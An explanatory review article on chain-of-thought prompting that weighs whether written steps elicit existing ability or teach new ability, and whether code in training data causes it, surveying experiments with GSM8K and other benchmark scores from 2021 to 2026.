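# Chain-of-thought prompting as elicitation, and whether training on code produces the ability to reason

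## What chain-of-thought prompting is, and the two claims made about it

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. The user changes only the prompt, either by including worked examples or by adding an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". On problems that take several steps, the same model often gets many more answers right this way than under direct answering, where it writes no steps. The difference between the two scores is the chain-of-thought gain. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) named the technique.

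People have made two claims about chain-of-thought prompting. The first is that the prompt adds no ability and only draws out one the model already had. The second is that the model got that ability from computer code in its training data. Both claims need to be more precise before any evidence can count against them.

### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To produce text, a program picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set by training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model runs over a huge corpus and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody has to label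 the data by hand. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) explains that for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, the correct label at each position was the next token in the source.

A base model is one that has only been pretrained. Most models the public uses have been trained further to follow instructions or to reason at length. If one of those writes good chains of thought, the ability may come from the further training rather than from pretraining.

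Base models continue text and do not reliably carry out requests, so users pose a task as a pattern to continue. In few-shot prompting they put a handful of solved examples in front of the new question. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, write such a prompt as

p = ⟨x₁ · y₁⟩ ‖ ⟨x₂ · y₂⟩ ‖ … ‖ ⟨xₖ · yₖ⟩

where each x is a question, each y its answer, and ‖ joins one example to the next. For chain-of-thought prompting the user inserts a written solution t between question and answer, so that each example becomes ⟨x · t · y⟩. The new question goes at the end, and the likeliest continuation is now a t followed by a y. The weights stay the same throughout.

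Many of the experiments on this subject use one benchmark, GSM8K. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a set of about 8,500 grade-school problems written by people, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. In a typical problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the solver has to work out how many each person gets (six). The problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. Each comes with a solution in ordinary prose, which made the set useful for studying written steps as well as answers.

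### One question, answered twice

Wei and colleagues begin with two prompts that contain the same solved example and differ only in its answer. The question is how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. The answer in the standard prompt gives only the total, 11, while the answer in the chain-of-thought prompt first shows the steps: Roger started with 5, two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11.

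Both prompts then end with a question about how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. The model incorrectly answered 27 after the standard prompt. After the chain-of-thought prompt, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

The standard prompt is a fair comparison because it also includes a solved example. The model has seen the format and the kind of question in both cases, and only the working is different. Wei and colleagues chose this pair of outputs to illustrate the method, and one pair proves little, but in their measurements chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the GSM8K scores of the largest models they tried. They call the steps a "chain of thought" rather than an explanation because explanations usually come after an answer, whereas these steps come before it and can still affect it.

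### What a prompt can change

Let q be the question, a an answer, and c a chain of thought, counting "no steps at all" as the empty chain. The rules of probability give

P(a | q) = Σ_c P(c | q) × P(a | q, c)

The probability that the model gives answer a is the probability that it writes a particular chain of thought times the probability that it then answers a, summed over all the chains it could write. When the model answers directly, the empty chain has probability 1.

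As an invented example, suppose a model gets the cafeteria question right 20 percent of the time with no steps and 95 percent of the time after a sound chain. If it writes a sound chain on 2 percent of attempts and no steps on the rest, its overall chance of being right is 0.98 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.95, or about 21.5 percent. If a prompt raises the share of sound chains to 80 percent, that chance becomes 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.95, or 80 percent. The whole gain comes from writing sound chains more often, since the model's accuracy with no steps and its accuracy after a sound chain have not changed.

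Gwern speculates in *NN Inner Monologue*, an online overview of the technique, that models go straight to the answer unless prompted otherwise because the text they learn to imitate very rarely shows the work behind an answer.

With the prompt p and the weights θ written in, the formula reads

P_θ(a | p, q) = Σ_c P_θ(c | p, q) × P_θ(a | p, q, c)

Prompting changes p, while training changes θ. The prompt appears in both factors, so good examples might also improve how the model gets from a finished chain to its answer. Nobody can sum over all possible chains, but it is possible to sample some. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Huang and Chang, 2022) describes self-consistency, which samples many different chains for one question and takes the most common answer. If P(a | q, c) were the same for every c, the chain would have no effect on the answer, and making some chains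 more likely than others would not help.

### Elicitation and teaching

Elicitation raises a model's performance by drawing on what its weights already hold, whereas teaching supplies something they lack. Huang and Chang come close to saying that a prompt can only elicit. They write that prompting does not improve a model's reasoning capabilities, because the parameters stay unchanged, and that it cannot enable a model to solve tasks beyond its current capabilities.

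However, a prompt can contribute information even when the weights stay fixed. Someone could paste in the rules of a game invented that morning, and a model that then played legally would be relying heavily on the prompt. Wei and colleagues concede something similar about their toy tasks, such as joining the last letters of the words in a name, where the examples supply the whole solution procedure and the model only has to repeat it on new symbols.

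Translation is the opposite case. A few sentence pairs could hardly teach a model French, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights. Reynolds and McDonell argue that few-shot examples mostly serve to locate a task the model has already learned. They tested French-to-English translation on two GPT-3 models, scored by BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. On the larger model, a bare prompt with the names of the two languages and a colon scored 33.3, while ten solved examples in OpenAI's own format scored 27.9. Adding one example to the bare prompt lowered its score to 27.6. However, the experiment covers only one task, and on the smaller model the ten-example prompt scored slightly higher than the bare prompt, 25.1 to 23.5.

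Word problems fall somewhere in between. Eight solved examples cannot teach a model English or arithmetic, but they could conceivably teach it a way to break a problem down.

For fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrower set of examples, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, put the distinction on a quantitative footing. They go through the n training examples in order and add up the model's loss ℓ on each one just before it trains on that example. Then they subtract the loss that the finished model, with weights θ*, would incur on n fresh examples:

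EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L_test(θ*)

The remainder, measured in bits, is the predictive information that training moved from the data into the weights. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so this quantity averages zero, and the relevant quantity is instead how much information the prompt carries. Two points from Donoway and colleagues still apply. First, a latent capability and an absent one can look identical in a model's behaviour, so a poor score under direct answering is weak evidence that the capability is absent. Second, one example can remove many bits of uncertainty about an underlying rule, so even a short prompt may have taught the model something.

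### Written steps before 2022

The idea of putting steps before answers is older than the name, and the early work differs mainly in how much training it took.

Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, trained a network from scratch on about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems with written rationales. Their model generated a series of small operations that printed the rationale when run, and it chose an option only at the end. The model doubled the baseline's accuracy, and without the rationales the learning procedure failed altogether. They treat the rationale as a hidden variable that produces the answer, as in the formula above.

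Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained GPT-3 models on the GSM8K solutions. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6 percent of the test problems. When they fine-tuned it to output the answer with no steps, it solved 5.2 percent. Reasoning may not explain the whole gap, because they also trained their models to call a calculator inside the written solution, and a model that outputs only the answer can't use it.

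Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, let a model write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before answering, because a model spends a fixed amount of computation on each token, however hard the problem is. These results could be the carries in a long addition, or the value of every variable after each line of a running Python program. Most of their experiments involved fine-tuning, but some were essentially chain-of-thought prompting. In one of these, a model with 137 billion parameters was given four examples in the prompt and no training, and it evaluated 20.1 percent of a set of polynomials correctly using the scratchpad, against 8.8 percent directly. But after fine-tuning on only 374 real programming tasks, the model predicted program outputs correctly less often with a scratchpad (5 percent) than without one (10 percent).

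Hobbyists had discovered the technique even earlier. Gwern dates the discovery to July 2020, when users of GPT-3 and of AI Dungeon, a text game built on it, found that the model failed at simple multiplication but could often do it if they wrote a dialogue with a character who worked through the problem. Alex Reisner, in an April 2026 article for The Atlantic, credits gamers on the forum 4chan. Zachary Robertson, in *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, describes leading GPT-3 through the sum of a list, with one copy of the model returning the first item and another keeping the running total. These reports are anecdotes. Robertson guided the model by hand and twice had it try again, and a reader who pasted in the opening prompt got a different result. But the reports do show people getting step-by-step solutions from a model whose developers had not set out to build in that ability.

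### What would refute each claim

According to the elicitation claim, a model that gains from chain-of-thought prompting already gave useful chains a real probability without the prompt, and already tended to answer correctly after them. Wei and colleagues lean toward this claim when they call standard prompting "a lower bound" on what large models can do. The claim is empty if "ability" covers anything that fixed weights can do under some prompt, since no result could then count against it. Under a narrower meaning of "ability", the claim would fail if the gain appeared only when the prompt spelled out the method for the problem at hand and vanished under a general instruction to work in steps. It would also be weakened if useful chains never appeared in a very large number of samples drawn without the prompt.

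An ability that is "already present" when a model is prompted may have come from training after pretraining. Wei and colleagues presume that the GPT-3 versions they tested had been further trained to follow instructions. Crediting pretraining would therefore require finding the gain in a base model.

The code hypothesis is the claim that training on source code causes the ability to reason in a chain of thought. A 2022 essay by Fu, Peng and Khot popularized it. Huang and Chang repeat it cautiously in their survey. They report that models trained on scientific and mathematical data do better on quantitative problems under chain-of-thought prompting, and add in a footnote that this "may also be true" of models trained with code. The hypothesis is easily confused with a separate finding in the same survey, that models trained on code do better on some reasoning tasks when the prompt has them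 write their reasoning as a program. That finding is about the form of the steps and leaves open whether code is the reason a model can write useful steps in ordinary prose.

"Causes" can mean at least three things here. It may mean that code is necessary, so that no model shows a gain without it. A model with a clear gain and no code in its training corpus would refute this, though code might still help. It is hard to be sure that a corpus contains no code, because fragments turn up all over the web, in forum answers and tutorials, and a filter that removes program files will miss many of them.

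The claim may instead mean that code is sufficient, in that training on ordinary text plus plenty of code lets a model gain from chain-of-thought prompting. The ordinary text is needed because a model trained only on programs would struggle to read the question. A large enough model trained on this mix would refute the claim if it showed no gain. In 2022 Wei and colleagues saw gains only at around 100 billion parameters, so a much smaller model of that period might fail because of its size.

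The weakest version is that adding code raises the chain-of-thought gain by more than adding the same amount of other text would. To test this, a researcher has to train models that match in size, amount of data and method, and differ only in how much of the data is code. If the gain were the same across several sizes and several shares of code, that would be strong evidence against the claim, though a single null result from a small experiment would not be enough. The researcher has to compare gains, not just scores. If code raised the score for direct answers from 10 to 15 percent and the score for answers with written steps from 30 to 35 percent, the gain would still be 20 points, and code would have helped with something other than the use of written steps.

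What counts as code also matters. Pure code means standalone programs with the surrounding explanation removed. Mixed code and text means tutorials, notebooks and question-and-answer pages, where someone explains in prose what each piece of a program is for. If only the mixed kind raised the gain, the explanations might be the cause.

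## Experiments that change only the prompt

Changing a prompt is easy, so the first evidence about elicitation came from keeping a model fixed and varying the text before the question. Researchers moved the reasoning steps after the answer, replaced them with dots or nonsense, and eventually removed the examples. Most of this work dates from 2022, and newer models have surpassed its scores. Wei and colleagues' best GSM8K score from chain-of-thought prompting, without an added calculator, was 63.1 percent, whereas the three open models in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), the largest with 32 billion parameters, score between 70 and 94 percent with written steps. The older experiments are still useful because they show how scores change with the prompt.

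### Eight worked examples

Wei and colleagues tested five families of models: GPT-3 and Codex from OpenAI, and LaMDA, PaLM and UL2 from Google. One author wrote out solutions to eight simple word problems, without trying several wordings to see which scored best. These eight examples preceded every question in four of the five sets of word problems. The fifth set, which is multiple choice, had four examples of its own. All the models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so the scores don't depend on random sampling.

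On GSM8K, the effect of the steps depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Parameters | Direct answering (%) | With written steps (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420 million | 2.6 | 0.4 | −2.2 |
| LaMDA | 2 billion | 3.6 | 1.9 | −1.7 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
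| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |

Chain-of-thought prompting raised the largest GPT-3 model's score from 15.6 to 46.9 percent. Codex, which OpenAI trained on code, gained 43.4 points, the most of any model. The score of UL2, which has 20 billion parameters, barely changed, and every model with fewer than 10 billion parameters did worse with chain-of-thought prompting than without it.

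The gain also depended on how many steps a problem required. On the one-step problems in MAWPS, another collection of word problems, chain-of-thought prompting lowered GPT-3's score from 90.9 to 88.8 percent and left the largest PaLM model's score unchanged at 94.1 percent. On MultiArith, a subset of MAWPS whose problems take several steps, the same PaLM model rose from 42.2 to 94.7 percent. Part of the reason is that a model already above 90 percent has little room to improve. But the largest LaMDA model started at 73.2 percent on the one-step problems and gained only 3 points, compared with 37.3 points on MultiArith. We would expect this if chain-of-thought prompting helps by dividing a problem into smaller steps, because a one-step problem can't be divided further.

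Outside mathematics the results were more mixed. The largest PaLM improved from 80.5 to 95.4 percent at judging whether sentences about sport are plausible, but only from 78.1 to 79.9 percent on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. GPT-3's score on CommonsenseQA fell by 6 points.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether a model could apply a procedure to longer inputs than those in the examples. The examples showed how to join the last letters of a two-word name, and the test names had up to four words. When the largest PaLM wrote out its steps, it got almost all the two-word names right, 94.8 percent of the three-word names and 63.0 percent of the four-word names. When it answered directly, it failed on the longer names. Results were similar on a second task, which asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people flip it or leave it alone. Large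 models could handle more people than the examples had, but less reliably. So the models were doing more than copying a template of fixed length. However, the examples showed them the procedure, so we can't tell from these tests whether the prompt elicited an ability the models already had or taught them a new one.

### How large a model has to be

Wei and colleagues concluded from these results that chain-of-thought prompting helps only models of around 100 billion parameters. Their own GSM8K scores fit that rule loosely at best. PaLM with 62 billion parameters gained more than twice as much as LaMDA with 137 billion, so something besides size affected the gains.

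The small models wrote fluent but illogical steps, and some outputs repeated themselves or never reached an answer. One problem was to find how many 6-inch pieces Tracy gets from a 4-foot wire. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the 540-billion-parameter PaLM converted the length to 48 inches and answered 8. Wei and colleagues sorted 45 of the smaller model's errors by hand and found 20 failures to understand the question and 18 chains with one step missing. The larger model fixed many of both kinds. Wei and colleagues called the gain "emergent", meaning that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from small models. But a chain is right only if every step is right, so steady improvement on single steps can look like a jump.

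The 100-billion-parameter threshold no longer holds. In *FOR-Prompting* (2025), Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters scores 7 percent on GSM8K when it answers directly and 23 percent with a chain of thought. In 2022, a chain of thought lowered the score of a GPT-3 model of about that size from 2.4 to 0.5 percent. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Qwen-2.5-7B scores 23.1 percent directly and at least 70 percent with a chain of thought, which gave the 8-billion-parameter PaLM no gain. Since the older and newer models are nearly the same size, the difference must come mostly from how developers now train small models. The scores don't show which part of the training is responsible, and it could be later training on worked solutions as easily as better pretraining. But size alone no longer explains why a small model fails to gain from a chain of thought. This matters for testing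 the code hypothesis because small models are the ones researchers can afford to train several times.

### Equations, dots and late steps

Adding worked solutions to a prompt puts more mathematics in the prompt and makes the output longer, with equations in it. Wei and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these changes by running three variants of the prompt on the largest LaMDA and PaLM models. The results are clearest for LaMDA on GSM8K, where it scored 6.5 percent with direct answering and 14.3 percent with full steps.

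In the first variant, the examples gave only an equation before the answer. LaMDA scored 5.4 percent, so producing an equation does not account for the gain. In one test problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of table tennis and 25 percent more in the next 20. Prompted for an equation, LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. This takes 25 percent of the minutes instead of the points. The arithmetic is also wrong, since the expression equals 9, which happens to be the right answer to the problem. Prompted for full steps, LaMDA correctly calculated that Mike scored 5 points in the second period and 9 altogether. On the easier MAWPS problems, equations alone raised the score from 43.2 to 50.1 percent, compared with 57.9 percent for full steps. Writing out the steps in sentences seems to matter most when the equation is hard to derive from the story.

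The second variant replaced the steps with a row of dots, one for each character in the equation. The dots gave LaMDA extra tokens, and so extra computation, but no content. LaMDA scored 6.4 percent, which suggests that extra computation alone does not explain the improvement from chain-of-thought prompting. However, nobody had trained LaMDA to use the dots, and later experiments with filler tokens in newer models have reopened the question.

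In the third variant, the examples gave the answer first and the steps afterwards. LaMDA scored 6.1 percent. On the last-letters task it got nothing right, compared with 5.8 percent when it answered directly and 77.5 percent when the steps came first. This variant is the most informative of the three because the prompt still contained all eight worked solutions. If reading them were enough to teach the model how to solve such problems, some benefit should have remained when it had to answer first, and none did. The model has to write its own steps before it answers. The examples may still have taught LaMDA a method that it could carry out only in writing, so the result shows that reading the solutions is not enough, but does not show that it taught the model nothing.

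When LaMDA's answer was right, the steps it wrote were mostly sound. Wei and colleagues read 50 such chains and judged 48 of them logically and mathematically correct (49 in their appendix). The exceptions reached the right answer by luck. In one, a third of 36 penguins go swimming and another third go inside to eat, and the question is how many are left. LaMDA calculated that a third is 12 and gave 12 as the answer without subtracting. Of 50 chains that ended in a wrong answer, 46 percent were almost right, with only a minor error such as an arithmetic mistake or one missing step, and the rest had serious problems of understanding or coherence. Lucky answers are rare on GSM8K because the answer can be any number, but Wei and colleagues warn that they are much more likely in multiple-choice tests. Even a sound chain may not be faithful, since the model may have computed its answer in some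 other way.

The exact wording of the examples made less difference on GSM8K than one might expect. Two more authors wrote their own steps for the same eight problems, and LaMDA scored 15.5 and 17.6 percent with them. It scored 11.1 percent with a deliberately terse version, and between 12.6 and 12.7 percent with three sets of examples from GSM8K's training problems, whose solutions crowd workers had written. All of these prompts scored well above direct answering. Wording mattered more on the coin-flip task, where the three authors' prompts scored 99.6, 77.5 and 71.4 percent. On a task that required reversing a list of five items, two authors could not write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly. A failed prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. But this result also suggests that on some tasks a good example contributes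 something the model would not come up with unaided.

### "Let's think step by step"

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, took out the examples and put one sentence in their place. Their method runs the model twice. First it sees the question followed by "Let's think step by step" and continues from there. Then it sees everything so far plus a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and completes it. For direct answering they skipped the first pass. With text-davinci-002, the same GPT-3 model that Wei and colleagues had used, they got these results:

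| Task | Direct answering (%) | "Let's think step by step" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 17.7 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| Algebra, multiple choice (AQuA) | 22.4 | 33.5 |
| Working out dates | 49.3 | 67.5 |
| Tracking three shuffled objects | 31.3 | 52.4 |
| Last letters of four words | 0.2 | 57.6 |
| Four coin flips | 12.8 | 91.4 |
| Easy word problems (SingleEq) | 74.6 | 78.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 | 64.6 |

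The phrase that asks for the answer inflates some of these gains. Direct answering scored 12.8 percent on yes-or-no questions about a coin, which is far below chance. With the plainer phrase "The answer is", direct answering scored 53.8 percent and step-by-step prompting scored 87.8 percent. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, a gain of 42 points disappeared with the plainer phrase. The gains on MultiArith and GSM8K hardly changed.

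The result favours elicitation because the added sentence contains no worked solution, no arithmetic and no hint about how to break down a word problem. The same wording is used for coin problems and algebra. Whatever method the model uses must therefore come from its weights. On the last-letters task, a model that got almost nothing right by answering directly solved more than half the problems when the sentence was added, although the prompt still gave no procedure.

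The researchers compared 16 sentences and reported which worked best. Selecting one of 16 can add at most four bits of information to the prompt, which is far too little to teach a model how to solve word problems.

The comparison of those 16 sentences on MultiArith also shows that, in terms of the formula for P(a | q), the useful sentences are those that make the model likely to write a chain at all. The single word "First," scored 77.3 percent, almost as much as the winning sentence, presumably because text that begins with "First" usually continues with a series of steps. "Let's think" on its own scored 57.5 percent. Sentences unrelated to reasoning did not help. "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5 percent and a remark about a nice restaurant nearby scored 17.5, against 17.7 for direct answering. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8 percent.

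Text-davinci-002 still did better with eight worked examples, scoring 48.7 percent on GSM8K. That is 38.3 points higher than its score when answering directly with no examples. Adding the one sentence alone produces 30.3 of those points, or about four fifths. The remaining fifth may come from what the examples teach the model, but some of it comes from tidier answers. Kojima and colleagues noticed that without examples the model sometimes only rephrased the question, or reached the right answer and then kept going until it had changed it.

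Text-davinci-002 is not a base model, so PaLM, which had no instruction training, is a better test of where the ability comes from. With the same sentence in its prompt, the largest PaLM went from 12.5 to 43.0 percent on GSM8K, so a base model already had the ability. The evidence on the original GPT-3 of 2020, also a base model, is less clear. Kojima and colleagues report that large enough versions of it also gained, but *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) found little gain in preliminary tests with worked examples.

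### Examples with broken reasoning

If the examples work by teaching the model how to reason, then examples of bad reasoning should teach it badly. Wang and colleagues rewrote all the worked solutions so that the steps no longer led to the answer. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The sound solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74 and subtracts 35 to get 39. The broken one reads:

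> So her sister had 42 - 32 = 10 chocolates more than Leah has.

It then adds 35 to the 10 and subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39, which is the correct answer. The incorrect steps still mention Leah, her sister and the chocolates.

They tested four models on 800 GSM8K problems. The last column of the table comes from a separate prompt in which the steps followed logically but involved different people, objects and numbers from those in the question.

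| Model | Direct answering (%) | Sound steps (%) | Broken steps (%) | Share of gain that survived | Off-topic steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4 | 48.5 | 39.5 | 73% | 11.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 92% | 16.2 |
| PaLM | 15.0 | 37.0 | 31.8 | 76% | 16.4 |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8 | 63.8 | 64.4 | all | 64.5 |

Wang and colleagues say the models kept 80 to 90 percent or more of their performance. That figure compares whole scores, including the part a model gets by direct answering. Text-davinci-002 kept 73 percent of its gain over direct answering. The chains it wrote after the broken examples looked just like the usual ones, and when the answer was right, the reasoning was nearly always valid. Since the prompt contained eight bad solutions, the model can't have learned from it how to write good ones.

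The prompt with sound examples did systematically better than the one with broken examples, although Wang and colleagues doubt this. In their own data, there were 196 problems that only one of the two prompts got right. The sound examples got 134 of these and the broken ones 62, a split far too uneven to be chance. So for text-davinci-002 and PaLM, about a quarter of the gain depended on correct reasoning in the examples.

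The models also followed other features of the examples closely. When the steps in the examples were off-topic, text-davinci-002 did worse than with no steps at all. In 15 of 20 outputs that the researchers read, the model's own steps were also off-topic, often about stock subjects such as cats and dogs or passengers and buses. Most of the examples in that prompt also gave the wrong final answer, so the off-topic steps may not be the only cause of the lower score. Shuffling the steps cut the score to 23.1 percent. The researchers interpret these results to mean that examples mostly show the model what kind of text to produce, namely steps that are in order and about the question, and that the ability to get the steps right comes from pretraining.

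Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM that Google trained further on step-by-step solutions to arithmetic and factual questions. Damaging the examples in its prompt, whatever the kind of damage, made little difference to its performance. This is a clear case of elicitation, but of something the model learned after pretraining. The evidence that prompting elicits an ability learned in pretraining comes from PaLM itself, which kept 76 percent of its gain with damaged examples.

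Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, altered the examples in other ways, mainly with the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. On GSM8K, the model scored 10.1 percent when answering directly and 27.4 percent when the examples included normal reasoning steps. With false equations such as 5 + 3 = 7 in the examples, it scored 24.4 percent, keeping 83 percent of the gain. Replacing the numbers with Greek letters gave 25.7 percent, and putting the sentences in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars* gave 23.2 percent. Removing the equations but keeping the sentences gave 21.5 percent. Removing the sentences but keeping the equations gave 10.0 percent, no gain, which agrees with what Wei and colleagues had found for LaMDA. Wang and colleagues point out that many of these altered examples are still correct, because the questions changed along with the steps. That objection is fair for the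 Greek letters but doesn't apply to the false equations.

The results were very different for the sports questions, which ask whether a sentence such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" is plausible. The steps name the player's sport and the sport the action belongs to. PaLM scored 71.1 percent when it answered directly and 93.7 percent with correct steps. When the steps in the examples named the wrong sport, the model followed them and scored 46.0 percent, slightly worse than guessing.

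### What models pick up from examples

The broken-example studies used only a handful of examples per prompt. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested larger numbers on newer open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They made one set of examples with wrong steps, for instance by swapping plus and minus signs, and another with correct steps but wrong answers. With four or five examples, the errors made little difference to accuracy, as in 2022. With 40, they roughly halved accuracy on GSM8K and on questions about dates. So it takes many bad examples to override a model's prior habits.

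The results on coin flips were different again. Models shown examples with inverted answers inverted their own, even at 8 billion parameters. Examples with false steps but correct answers had little effect. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh found the reverse on the sports questions, where false steps did the harm. Both tasks have two possible answers, so the small number of answers can't be the whole explanation.

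Yang and colleagues conclude that models learn patterns of reasoning from examples as well as relying on pretraining. The halving at 40 examples is good evidence that models use the content of the steps, but weaker evidence about where the ordinary gain comes from. Enough bad examples can mislead a model, but that does not mean that eight good ones taught it to reason, and most of the gain appears with broken examples or with none.

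The researchers also counted words in the output of base models given worked examples from the wrong task, such as coin-flip examples before GSM8K questions. The models still did mathematics about the question, but they copied connecting words like "so" and "then" from the examples and used fewer verbs than after "Let's think step by step". Accuracy was highest with a moderate number of verbs. The researchers take the verb count as a sign that the models imitate the depth of the reasoning as well as its phrasing. However, verb count is a crude measure of depth, and its link to accuracy is only a correlation.

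Some of the wrong-task examples worked nearly as well as the right ones and clearly better than the bare instruction. In 2022 Kojima and colleagues had found much less transfer. When they put commonsense examples in front of MultiArith problems, text-davinci-002 scored 27.0 percent, against 88.2 percent with matching examples. The gap was smaller on AQuA, at 31.9 percent against 39.0, probably because the commonsense examples and AQuA are both multiple choice. Newer models seem better at learning to work in steps from an example without copying its format.

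Examples can also change how long a model reasons. Yang and colleagues took long chains of thought from reasoning models, which developers train to write at length without being asked, and used them as examples for ordinary models. The base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 26.8 percent on GSM8K with short hand-written examples and up to 46.2 percent with long ones, and its outputs began to include reflection and backtracking. On MATH-500, a set of much harder problems, the long examples raised its score only from 11.2 to 12.5 percent at best. No prompt in the study brought the base model close to the GSM8K score of the instruction-trained version, which was 77.0 percent with the short examples.

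*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that traditional worked examples add little to what recent open models achieve with a plain instruction, and considered whether the models' own steps are simply better than those in the examples. Examples can even make reasoning models perform worse. *From Harm to Help* (2025) found that when an example is worded much like the new question, a model often treats the two as the same problem and copies the example's intermediate steps, and sometimes its conclusion.

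## How much written steps add in newer models

Recent open models gain little from worked examples in the prompt, but this doesn't show how much they gain from writing out the steps, or on which tasks. Wei and colleagues found large gains on arithmetic and small or negative ones on questions about everyday life, though they tried few benchmarks outside mathematics. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, checked how general that pattern is by collecting other researchers' results and then running their own tests.

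### Where the gains are

Sprague and colleagues searched all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with direct answering, in 1,218 experiments. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without. They don't count this difference as an improvement, because a chain of thought uses more computation, and direct answering might do as well if it used the same amount to combine answers to several prompts.

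Published comparisons may flatter the technique, since researchers are more likely to report a method that worked. The new tests avoid that problem. They covered 14 models and 20 datasets, with one prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning and another asking for the answer immediately. These are some of the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Task | Direct answering (%) | With written steps (%) | Gain (points) |
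|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 58.8 | 95.8 | +37.0 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 35.2 | 73.3 | +38.1 |
| Mixed hard puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) | 64.5 | 84.6 | +20.1 |
| Formal logic (FOLIO) | 62.6 | 79.8 | +17.2 |
| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 70.8 | 87.6 | +16.8 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 83.4 | 87.5 | +4.1 |
| Everyday physics (PIQA) | 95.5 | 95.9 | +0.4 |
| Questions that need several facts (StrategyQA) | 85.5 | 84.5 | −1.0 |

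On GSM8K, GPT-4o scored slightly higher answering directly than the largest PaLM model had scored with written steps in 2022 (56.9 percent). Written steps still raised GPT-4o's score by almost as much as the 39 points they had added for PaLM, so better direct answering had not yet made them less useful on this benchmark. But GPT-4o already scored 95.8 percent with written steps, so the gain can only shrink as direct answering improves further.

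Even the small gain on MMLU comes mostly from mathematics. Sprague and colleagues separated the questions by whether the question or the model's response contained an equals sign, and as much as 95 percent of the total gain came from questions where one appeared. This test is crude because the model's own output helps determine how a question is classified, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such an uneven split.

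Sprague and colleagues conclude that steps help substantially *only* on mathematical, logical or algorithmic problems, which is a little too strong. Of the 182 comparisons on knowledge, commonsense and what they call soft reasoning, 59 showed a statistically significant gain, and only 26 of those were on MMLU and its harder successor. They explain the gains on the murder mysteries by calling them "semi-symbolic", since the culprit is whoever has a motive, the means and an opportunity. That is reasonable, but their conclusion is harder to refute if the category can be stretched to include ordinary stories.

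To find out why mathematics and logic benefit, the researchers separated planning from execution. For GSM8K, the model first wrote a Python program that expressed the problem. It then either gave the answer immediately, worked through the program in written steps, or passed it to a Python interpreter. On many datasets, most of the gain appeared only when the model also worked through the program in writing, and the interpreter usually executed the program more accurately than the model did. A question about everyday life may involve reasoning, but it seldom requires keeping track of a series of exact intermediate results.

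### When the model writes steps anyway

Adding "Let's think step by step" to a question may not improve a newer model's answer, because the model would have written steps anyway. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) reported that ChatGPT models did this on puzzles designed to invite a wrong first answer. According to Sprague and colleagues, ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 wrote steps by default on reasoning problems by 2024. *Semantic Deception* (2025) notes that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 always write a chain of thought first, and that DeepSeek V3, which is not a reasoning model, also includes one in its answers.

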